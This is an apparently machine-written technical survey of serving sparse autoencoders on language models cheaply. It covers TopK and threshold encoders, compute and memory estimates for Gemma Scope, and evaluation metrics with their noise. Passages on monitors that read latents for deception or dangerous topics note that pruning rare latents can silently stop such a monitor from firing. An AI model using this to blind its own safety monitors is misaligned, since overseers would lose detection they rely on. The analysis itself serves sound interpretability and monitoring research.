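# Sparse dictionaries built for cheap inference: TopK, Matryoshka truncation and latent pruning

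## What does it cost to read a model's features, and where does the cost lie?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to read the concepts represented inside it. It takes a long vector of numbers from the middle of the model and rewrites it as a short list of active units. If training has gone well, a person can name what many of those units respond to, such as a language, a topic or a tone of voice. An SAE that runs on live traffic must do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes, using memory and computation that the model also needs. Engineers can reduce this load in four main ways: set a fixed limit on the number of active units, train nested dictionaries of units that an operator can cut short, delete units that never fire or do not matter for the task, and write GPU routines that skip zeros.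 How much each method saves depends on which part of the SAE uses the most memory and computation.

A transformer language model represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. The values at any point in the stack are the model's activations. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes this stream as the bottleneck through which information passes from earlier layers to all later ones. SAEs are usually attached there for that reason. The paper's collection, also called Gemma Scope, contains more than 400 SAEs trained at Google DeepMind on the open Gemma 2 models.

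A single coordinate of an activation vector seldom matches a single concept. The working hypothesis is that each concept, or feature, has its own direction in the space, and that the model holds more features than the space has dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) explains that only $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but exponentially more fit if they can be slightly off perpendicular. The overlap between them does little harm as long as few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore needs an overcomplete dictionary, one with many more directions than dimensions. Nobody knows how many are enough. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that a frontier model needs a very large number.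 They trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4 and found that their measures of quality generally improved as the dictionary grew. This favours larger dictionaries, which take more compute to run.

The SAE itself is two equations. Write $x$ for the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $m$ for the width of the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

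The encoder multiplies $x$ by an $m \times d$ matrix, which gives one number per unit, its pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these to zero, keeping either the $k$ largest (TopK) or those above a threshold. The result, $f(x)$, is the code. The decoder multiplies the code by a $d \times m$ matrix, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of a few of the matrix's columns. Each column is one direction in the dictionary. As in Lieberum and colleagues' paper, "latent" here means a unit of the code, and "feature" means the concept it is supposed to represent. After training, Lieberum and colleagues also fold the input scaling and an extra bias term into the encoder's weights, so serving needs only the two equations.

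### Work per token

Each latent's pre-activation is a dot product of length $d$, which takes about $d$ multiplications and $d$ additions. The encoder therefore does about $2dm$ operations per token for all $m$ latents. In this form it cannot skip any of these operations, because the input has no zeros and the active latents are not known until the pre-activations have been computed.

The decoder needs only $2dk$ operations if it skips the zeros in the code, because only the columns for the $k$ active latents contribute to the sum. A decoder that processes the zeros too needs $2dm$ operations, as the encoder does. That is $m/k$ times as many, and $m/k$ is usually in the hundreds.

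Gemma 2 2B, the smallest Gemma 2 model, has 26 layers and activation vectors with 2,304 entries (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). Gemma Scope includes SAEs with 65,536 latents for every layer. The encoder of one such SAE has $2{,}304 \times 65{,}536$, or about 151 million, weights. It performs about 302 million operations per token and takes up 302 MB of memory at 16 bits per weight. One released SAE of this width, at layer 12, has an average of 72 active latents per token, according to a table in Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. A sparse decoder for it performs $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 72$, or about 0.33 million, operations per token, roughly 900 times fewer than the encoder.

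For comparison, a model's forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token, excluding the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Gemma 2 2B has 2.02 billion weights outside its embedding table and 590 million in it, which count because the model uses the table again at the end to score every token in its vocabulary. Its forward pass therefore takes about 5.2 billion operations per token.

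| Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 65,536 latents | Operations per token | 16-bit weights in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, one layer | 302 million | 302 MB |
| Dense decoder, one layer | 302 million | 302 MB |
| Sparse decoder, one layer, 72 active latents | 0.33 million | 302 MB (0.33 MB read per token) |
| Encoders, all 26 layers | 7.9 billion | 7.9 GB |
| The model's own forward pass | 5.2 billion | 5.2 GB |

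One encoder adds about 6% to the model's computation, which many operators could accept. Encoders on all 26 layers add 150%, because each layer has about 78 million weights and its encoder has nearly twice as many. Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs of this width on the outputs of each layer's two sub-layers, attention and MLP. Running the encoders for all three sites on every layer would take about 23 billion operations per token, more than four times the model's own computation.

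An encoder's compute is proportional to its number of latents. With 16,384 latents, a single encoder needs about 1.4% as much compute as the forward pass. With a million latents, which Gemma Scope offers at three layers of this model, it needs over 90%. Encoders still need substantial compute relative to the forward pass in bigger models, because the activation vectors are longer and the SAEs tend to be wider. In Gemma 2 9B, activation vectors have 3,584 entries, and Gemma Scope provides SAEs with 131,072 latents at every layer. One of these encoders again needs about 5% as much compute as the forward pass, and all 42 together need about twice as much as the forward pass.

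### Small batches and large ones

How long a step takes depends on memory traffic as well as the number of operations. A GPU has to fetch weights from its main memory before it can multiply by them. Fetching and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two determines the time. Which one is slower depends on arithmetic intensity, which *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) defines as the number of operations per byte fetched. A step with low intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic does not shorten it, while a step with high intensity is compute-bound.

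Language models meet both conditions in ordinary use. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the two phases of serving. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, running all its layers for each new token. During decode, a server batches many users' sequences and fetches the weights once per step for all of them. The arithmetic grows with the batch but the weight fetch does not, so above some critical batch size the multiplications become the bottleneck.

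The encoder of an SAE follows this pattern exactly, since it is one more matrix of shared weights. For a single token, the example above does 302 million operations on 302 MB of weights, or one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of one to two for single-token decode in general, and the hardware could sustain far more. With $B$ tokens in the batch, the intensity is close to $B$ operations per byte. If a chip can do 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, encoding 300 tokens takes about as long as encoding one, and each token after that adds to the time.

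The batch size at which inference stops being limited by memory bandwidth and becomes limited by arithmetic depends on the machine. *PAPI* (2025) places it at about 32 sequences for OPT-30B, an older open model, but each sequence in that analysis was also checking eight drafted tokens at once, so about 256 tokens shared each fetch of the weights. *SPAD* (2025) gives a similar range: prefill on a prompt of only 64 tokens is sensitive to memory bandwidth, and decode with a batch of 256 begins to be sensitive to arithmetic. Attention is the exception in all of these accounts, because each sequence has to reread its own stored context and batching can't share that traffic. An SAE encoder stores no context for each sequence, so batching helps it as much as it helps the model's other weight matrices. Engineers often assume that a server has become compute-bound when throughput stops rising at large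 batch sizes, but *Mind the Memory Gap* traces that assumption to an oversimplified view of prefill and decode. Operators therefore have to measure whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits their SAE.

The percentages in the table also hold fairly well for weight traffic. The encoder and the model both do two operations per two-byte weight, so one layer's encoder adds about 6% to the weight traffic as well as to the arithmetic. Which savings matter depends on the batch size. A method that removes arithmetic but still fetches every weight doesn't help a small batch. Storing the weights in fewer bits does, even though the number of operations stays the same. Deleting latents, along with their rows of the encoder, helps both small and large batches.

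### Who needs the decoder?

People run SAEs on a working model for at least three purposes, and these call on different parts of the network.

A monitor reads features to check whether latents that represent, say, deception or a dangerous topic are active, and raises a flag if they are. It needs only the sparse code, so the operator can leave the decoder out of the serving system and free its 302 MB.

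Reconstruction and steering change what the model does next. Replacing the activation with $\hat{x}$, to test whether the SAE has captured what matters, requires both the encoder and the decoder. Turning a latent up or down relative to its current value also requires both, but the edit uses only that latent's decoder column. Adding a fixed amount of one direction to every token requires no encoder, just one decoder column and about $d$ additions per token. The next layer cannot start until the edited activation is ready, whereas a monitor that only writes to a log can lag slightly behind.

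The last purpose is to store the codes and search them later, for instance to find every past conversation in which some latent fired. The server runs the encoder once per token and keeps the indices and values of the active latents. With 65,536 latents, an index fits in two bytes, so 72 active latents with two-byte values take 288 bytes, one sixteenth of the 4,608 bytes the raw activation takes at the same precision. This saving matters at scale. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB of disk to store activations for 8 billion tokens from a single site in the 9B model, at 32 bits per number. They still judged it at least ten times cheaper to keep activations for 10 to 100 days than to regenerate them once. The decoder is needed only if someone later wants to rebuild activations from the stored codes, and then only for the tokens they pick.

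A monitor that only reads features gains nothing from a faster decoder. In the Gemma example, it needs 302 million operations whether the decoder is dense or sparse. When activations are also reconstructed, replacing a dense decoder with a sparse one cuts the total from 604 million operations to 302 million. The encoder then accounts for 99.9% of the total, so speeding up the decoder further would save almost nothing. An SAE's sparsity doesn't reduce the work of reading its features, because the zeros appear only after the encoder has finished its matrix multiplication.

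Much of the earlier work has nevertheless focused on the decoder, as Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) note in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*. They add that every forward pass still needs the full dense projection in the encoder. Their own design, KronSAE, shrinks that projection. It computes a smaller set of intermediate units, arranges them in groups, and forms each latent from a pair within a group, so the latent can be active only when both units are. In one configuration, 8,192 intermediate units generate 16,384 latents, which halves the size of the projection. They report that KronSAE can cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while the share of variance explained by the reconstruction falls by less than 1%. However, an operator cannot apply KronSAE to an existing SAE, because the pairing has to be there from the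 start of training.

### One pass against many

The encoder is the expensive part of an SAE, but it is already a shortcut. The older method, sparse coding, takes a dictionary and solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector,

$$\min_{z}\; \|x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where the first term asks for a good reconstruction and the second for few and small entries in the code $z$. Standard algorithms reach the answer by repeated small corrections, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, and every correction costs at least as much as multiplying by the dictionary. An SAE encoder learns during training to guess the answer in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, since the cost of training spreads over all later uses. The price is that the guess may be worse than the best available code, and the difference is the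 amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) puts the trade in the same terms: the encoder gains its speed by restricting the codes it can return.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero. Their theorem concerns $m$ possible sources, of which at most $k$ are non-zero at any time, with $k$ at least 2. The sources are projected linearly into $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is smaller than $m$ but at least $k \log(m/k)$, and the projection satisfies a standard regularity condition (restricted isometry). Compressed sensing theory then guarantees that a good enough algorithm can recover the sources, up to their signs, but an encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity cannot recover all of them. The encoder's pre-activations are a linear function of a $d$-dimensional vector, so they span at most $d$ dimensions, while the sparse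 sources span $m$. The theorem covers all sparse signals of this kind together. It does not establish how large the gap is on a real model's activations, or whether anyone reading features would notice it.

O'Neill and colleagues tested this, with mixed results. On synthetic data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources, sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better than the SAE did. On real activations from GPT-2 Small, they compared three dictionaries of 16,896 latents: an SAE, a version whose encoder had an additional hidden layer, and an iterative method that took 100 steps. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second one used it to predict where the latent would fire. The median score was about 0.6 for the SAE and the iterative method, and 0.83 for the encoder with the hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues think that suboptimal training held the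 iterative method back. They did not test TopK or threshold SAEs, which have since become common. They say that better encoders improve results with minimal increases in compute, which is hard to reconcile with the compute needed for inference in this case. The extra layer had 8,448 units, so by the count used above, the encoder needs about 11.5 times as much compute per token as the plain one.

Vafaii and colleagues analyze the limitation using probability. If two directions in the dictionary overlap without being parallel, evidence for one feature should count for less when the other feature already accounts for it, and how much less depends on the whole input. For a simple model of how features combine, they prove that no encoder that computes a latent from a single projection of the input can return the exact probability that the feature is present. This result covers threshold encoders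 but not TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the other pre-activations.

Their alternative, BeFOND, has no encoder. It starts from a prior guess and revises the code over $T$ steps, in which overlapping latents suppress one another. The computation grows in proportion to $T$. Each step multiplies by the dictionary and then by its transpose, which takes about 604 million operations for 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Their main evaluation uses ten steps, or about 6 billion operations, so reading a single layer takes more computation than the model's entire forward pass.

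The benefit of additional steps depends on the use. Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 40 at four dictionary widths. Scores on sparse probing, which measures how well one or five latents can classify texts by a known concept, peaked within the first few steps. Scores on disentanglement, which measures whether an intervention on the latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, generally kept improving with more steps.

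The comparison with one-pass SAEs shows the same split between probing and disentanglement. At 65,536 latents, BeFOND with ten steps reached a single-latent probing accuracy of 0.776, against 0.772 for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. A released Gemma Scope SAE of that width, with far more training data and 297 active latents, scored 0.779. The gap was larger on disentanglement, where BeFOND scored 0.814 and the best of the SAEs trained on the same tokens scored 0.745. BeFOND also learns its dictionary by a different rule, so only the test that varied the number of steps isolates the effect of longer inference. Swapping an iterative solver into an existing SAE may not bring the same benefit. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which that swap, with the dictionary unchanged, failed to close the gap in recovering features.

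All of this evidence on Gemma comes from one layer of one small model. This limited evidence gives little reason to run more than a few steps when monitoring for detection, but rather more reason to do so when editing activations.

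## How is the loss of interpretive fidelity measured?

Every way of reducing the compute an SAE needs can change which latents fire or how accurately they reconstruct the activation. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers use indirect measures of the reconstruction or the latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight of these measures into a test suite of the same name, the source of most of the procedures below.

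### Scoring the reconstruction

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error from always answering with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

If activations lie at a mean squared distance of 50 from their average, and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 10, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 10/50, or 0.2. Perfect reconstruction gives 0. Peter and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* that FVU weights errors in every direction equally, although the model may depend on some directions far more than others.

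Loss recovered tests what the model does with the reconstruction. The experimenter replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$ during the forward pass and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the intact model's loss, $H^*$ for the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activation,

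$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

If the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 2.7 with the SAE spliced in and 12.5 with the residual stream zeroed, the loss recovered is 98%. This sounds better than it is because, as Gao and colleagues note, zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Peter and Søgaard instead divide the intact loss by the spliced loss, which gives 93% in the example above, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

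Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between their ratio and FVU. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between reconstruction error and the model's loss when only the width of the SAE varied, but not when they changed $k$ on an SAE they had already trained. This is a reason to measure both reconstruction error and the model's loss after cutting down a trained SAE.

Neither measure shows whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each activation its own latent, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

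### Scoring the latents

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders by an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model, called the judge, predicts a latent's activity from a written explanation. The score has three common versions. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is usually the correlation with the real values. In detection, the judge picks out the passages on which the latent fires at all. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. For a city-name latent and the sentence "She flew to Paris in May", a simulation judge gives a number for every word, a detection judge answers yes or no for the sentence, and a fuzzing judge answers yes if "Paris" is marked and no if "May" is marked.

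SAEBench uses detection, in which a judge sees four passages that activate a given latent and ten random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy. A judge that rejected all fourteen passages would be right on ten, or 71%, so the useful range of scores starts well above zero.

These scores can also fail to penalize explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" gets a high simulation score, although it covers many cases where the latent does not fire. Detection against random passages probably has the same weakness, because few random passages contain the word.

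*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) illustrates a different kind of fault, feature absorption, with a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates once the dictionary has a separate latent for dates. Training encourages this because it rewards using one active latent instead of two. Anyone who relies on the number latent will then miss dates, an exception that isn't in the latent's explanation.

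Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption on spelling. They train a linear probe, a single direction learned from labelled examples, to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, and find the main latents for that letter. On each token that the probe classifies correctly, they add up how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction ($C_{\text{main}}$). If this falls short of the activation's own projection on that direction, they also add up the contributions of other latents ($C_{\text{abs}}$) and compute

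$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{\text{abs}}}{C_{\text{abs}} + C_{\text{main}}}.$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the token "short" and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3, the score is 0.75. The final score is the average over tokens. The charts show one minus this average, so higher is better.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" differently, to mean that a dictionary replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear with one shared direction for fruit. They study when this happens, and warn that results about which latents a dictionary contains don't carry over easily to results about which latents fire.

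Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. The experimenter averages each latent's activation over a text, picks the latents whose averages differ most between French texts and others, and trains a small classifier on those alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench does this with one, two and five latents on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets.

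Tests of targeted removal check whether the latents for a concept can be switched off, or edited, without disturbing anything else. SAEBench has four:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. The experimenter zeroes the latents most tied to gender and measures accuracy on balanced data. The score is the share of the gap to an unbiased classifier that this closes. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, SCR is 0.5.
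- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** zeroes the latents for one class and compares the damage. If the classifier for dentists loses 20 points and those for other professions lose 2 on average, TPP is 0.18.
- **RAVEL** is the disentanglement test on which BeFOND did well. The experimenter copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score averages success at the change and success at leaving other facts alone.
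- **Unlearning** holds latents for dangerous biology at negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how many biology questions the model then gets wrong while keeping at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects.

### Does better reconstruction predict better scores?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of the much smaller open model Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with between 20 and 1,000 active per token. They grouped the eight measures under reconstruction (loss recovered), interpretability (detection), concept detection (sparse probing and absorption) and disentanglement (the four removal tests). They advise against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

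They concluded that reconstruction quality at a given sparsity does not reliably predict the other scores. Gated SAEs, for example, recovered more of the loss than SAEs trained by p-annealing, another way of enforcing sparsity, but consistently did worse on absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, had middling reconstruction but some of the best scores on concepts. Large differences in reconstruction are somewhat informative, much more so than small ones. The original ReLU design, which only sets negative pre-activations to zero, was worst on loss recovered and also trailed the other designs on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

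Wider dictionaries generally recovered more of the loss and had better explanations, but for most designs they also had more absorption and lower SCR. A dictionary trained at a smaller size is therefore not worse in every respect. These results don't cover small dictionaries made by cutting down a large one.

### How much of a difference is noise?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six tests from SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents, changing only the test's random seed. The spread in scores shows how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is unlikely to be chance. On a smaller SAE from the same layer, with 16,384 latents, Chanin also shuffled the decoder's directions so that each latent wrote the wrong one, and separately replaced the whole SAE with random weights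 that gave the same number of active latents.

| Test | Intact SAE | Decoder shuffled | Random weights | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.008 |
| Detection | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.031 |
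| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or detection, because both tests use only the encoder's output. They are suitable for evaluating a monitor but insufficient for steering, because they can't detect damage to the decoder. The random SAE's detection score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by rejecting every passage.

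With a single latent, the smallest reliable difference is 0.035 for standard sparse probing and 0.004 for sae-probes. BeFOND's lead of 0.004 over the best one-pass SAE in single-latent probing is therefore within the noise by the first threshold and at its edge by the second. Its lead of almost 0.07 on disentanglement is far outside the noise.

Training also adds noise to the scores. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each and computed 34 scores for all of them. Only seven scores clearly separated the four variants from the noise: three measures closely related to reconstruction error, the share of latents still alive, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On standard one-latent probing and on SCR with ten latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. Comparing a finished SAE with its pruned or truncated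 version avoids this problem because both use the same trained weights. When an SAE that needs less compute at inference is trained from scratch, the noise remains, so a claim that it lost only 0.01 on some score needs support from several training runs.

SCR and TPP have more serious problems than noise. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and tested 35 SAEs trained on them. Sparse probing scores broadly tracked how well an SAE had recovered the true features, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. On SCR, however, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP.

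### What an average hides

FVU is an average over tokens, so frequent and strongly active latents dominate it. Suppose latent $j$ fires on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens, with mean squared activation $s_j^2$ when it fires. If the decoder directions have unit length and overlap little, deleting the latent adds roughly $p_j s_j^2$ to the average squared error.

Take an SAE with 65,536 latents, 72 active per token and an FVU of 0.2, and suppose that 30,000 of its latents fire on only one token in a million each, as strongly as the rest. Together they account for $30{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.03$ active latents per token out of 72. Deleting them all removes about $0.03/72$, or 0.04%, of the variance that the SAE explains:

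$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.2 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.03}{72} \approx 0.2003$$

Pruning has removed nearly half of the dictionary's latents but barely changed FVU. On a service that processes a billion tokens a day, a monitor attached to one of the removed latents would have fired about a thousand times a day before pruning and would never fire afterwards.

Real dictionaries show the same pattern less strongly. Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of three TopK SAEs by mean squared activation over all tokens, $p_j s_j^2$, and found that it falls roughly as a power of the rank, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. If those curves held across 65,536 latents, the weakest half would contribute between 1% and 5% of the total, and deleting it would raise an FVU of 0.2 to between 0.21 and 0.24. The true share is probably lower, since the measured values drop faster than the curve for the weakest latents.

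The other measures don't reliably detect the loss either. Loss recovered is also an average over tokens. Peter and Søgaard evaluated on 100,000 tokens, and a latent that fires on one in a million tokens has about a 90% chance of never firing in a sample that size. Sparse probing covers common concepts by design, because SAEBench keeps positive examples at 20% or more of each dataset.

Deleting latents can even improve absorption scores. In the earlier example, deleting the latent for "short" leaves only the "starts with S" latent's contribution of 1, so the absorption score falls from 0.75 to zero. But with a threshold encoder, the "starts with S" latent still fires as weakly on "short" as before, and no other latent now compensates for it.

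### Which measures suit which use?

When the dictionary is used only to read activations, the most direct test is to collect labelled examples of the event and compare how many are detected with the chosen latents, and how many false positives occur, before and after the cut. Examples of a rare event must be collected deliberately, because a random sample of text will contain almost none. Sparse probing, preferably on the larger set of datasets, covers a wider range of common concepts, though where labels exist a linear probe on the raw activations often does at least as well. Absorption matters when a monitor depends on a general latent such as "numbers". FVU matters little if the operator has removed the decoder, because the activations are no longer reconstructed.

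SAEs used for steering need tests that involve the decoder. RAVEL is the most dependable of these in Chanin's audit, and the loss recovered metric measures how much the reconstruction disturbs the model. SCR and TPP exclude that disturbance because Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after zeroing latents. They don't add it back in RAVEL, so RAVEL scores depend on how well the SAE reconstructs activations as well as how well it separates concepts.

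In discovery, researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for, so the number of explainable latents matters as much as their average score. If a dictionary has 60,000 latents with a mean detection score of 0.80, deleting 20,000 that average 0.70 raises the mean to 0.85, even though some of the deleted latents may have been the only ones representing their concepts. Full dictionaries are also incomplete. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, so a rare feature missing from a pruned dictionary may also have been missing from another full one.

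## What does a fixed number of active features save, and what does it lose?

Fixing the number of active latents per token, $k$, limits the size of the sparse code and the decoder's computation, but it doesn't shrink the encoder's matrix multiplication. Whether a latent is active also comes to depend on the other latents, which determines whether an operator can run part of a dictionary without the rest.

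### From digit images to language models

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained small autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and toys. For each image they computed every hidden unit's activation, kept the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero. They used no other nonlinearity and no penalty for sparsity. They wanted an encoder fast enough for problems where iterative sparse coding was too slow.

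They also proved a condition under which a single pass picks the right units. Suppose a signal is a sum of $k$ dictionary directions of unit length, with coefficients ranging from $z_1$ (largest) down to $z_k$ (smallest), and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two directions. If

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1},$$

the $k$ largest pre-activations belong to the $k$ true directions. This guarantee doesn't reach the SAEs in use today. With 64 equal coefficients, it requires every overlap to be below $1/128$, or about 0.008, but 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.02. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so selection may still work well in practice.

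A decade later, most SAEs for language models used ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1 .$$

The penalty pushes every active value towards zero, so activations systematically understate how strongly a feature is present, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains. It also controls how many latents are active only indirectly, so a designer who wants 64 active latents has to train SAEs with several values of $\lambda$ and see which comes closest.

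Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK and trained on reconstruction error alone. At 32,768 latents, TopK gave lower error than ReLU for the same number of active latents, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width. The advantage was larger still when they spliced the reconstructions into the language model and measured its loss.

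A test for shrinkage kept each token's set of active latents and recomputed their values to minimize reconstruction error. The values rose on average for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. This correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so TopK's advantage doesn't come only from avoiding shrinkage.

### Known sizes

With $k = 64$ and 65,536 latents, every token's code takes exactly 256 bytes. A server can therefore allocate its memory buffers in advance, store codes in fixed-length records and find any token's code without an index. The decoder reads 64 columns for each token, so its running time is predictable too.

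Software can easily lose these savings by storing the zeros. The encoder code printed in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* finds the $k$ largest values and their positions, then writes them into a vector of zeros as long as the dictionary. Stevens's similar routine in *Training SAEs* multiplies all the pre-activations by a mask of zeros and ones. Both routines are correct and convenient for training, but at 16 bits per entry their output takes 131 KB per token, while a list of the $k$ values and their positions takes 256 bytes. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, that is 537 MB instead of 1 MB. To save memory, the server has to keep the short lists and pass them directly to a decoder that can use them.

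### Selection comes after the expensive step

TopK chooses among pre-activations that the encoder has already computed, so the encoder's 302 million operations per token in the Gemma example stay the same for any $k$. Finding the largest values adds at least one comparison per latent, which is negligible next to the 4,608 operations that produced each pre-activation. Moving the data takes longer. A simple implementation writes all 65,536 pre-activations to the GPU's main memory and reads them back for selection, moving 262 KB per token. On a chip that can do 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, this traffic takes about a quarter as long as the encoder's arithmetic in a large batch. A GPU routine that combines encoding and selection can avoid some of this traffic.

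TopK also requires extra communication between GPUs when the dictionary is very wide. Gao and colleagues split their SAE with 16 million latents across 512 shards. Finding the $k$ largest pre-activations overall required comparing values across shards, so the GPUs had to exchange candidates on every forward pass. To limit the traffic, the team capped how many candidates each shard could contribute.

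### Spending the budget across a batch

A threshold encoder avoids this exchange. Its activation function, JumpReLU, treats each pre-activation $z$ separately:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the standard design, each latent has its own threshold $\theta$, learned during training, so the number of active latents can differ between tokens. The average number again depends on a penalty that the designer must tune.

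*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) sets the average number of active latents per token directly. During training, it keeps the $nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number kept can vary from token to token. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch has two tokens, the first with pre-activations 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the second with 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values, which gives the first token three active latents and the second token one. Ordinary TopK would keep two for each.

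*Priors in Time* (2025) explains that, in optimisation terms, a limit on the number of active latents acts like a penalty on each one. TopK sets a separate penalty for every token, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch.

A server can't use the batch rule directly, because the code for one user's token would then depend on which other users' tokens happened to share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation that survives in each of many batches, average these values, and use the result as a single threshold for all latents:

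$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$ after the selection. In the example, this batch would contribute 1.5 to the average. From then on, the SAE is a threshold encoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this conversion as part of the method, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it trains.

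The threshold has to be saved and loaded with the weights. In Stevens's implementation, the threshold is zero before training, and a zero threshold makes the SAE fall back to plain ReLU. An operator who loads the weights but not the threshold would get far more active latents and no error message.

### Latents that compete and latents that don't

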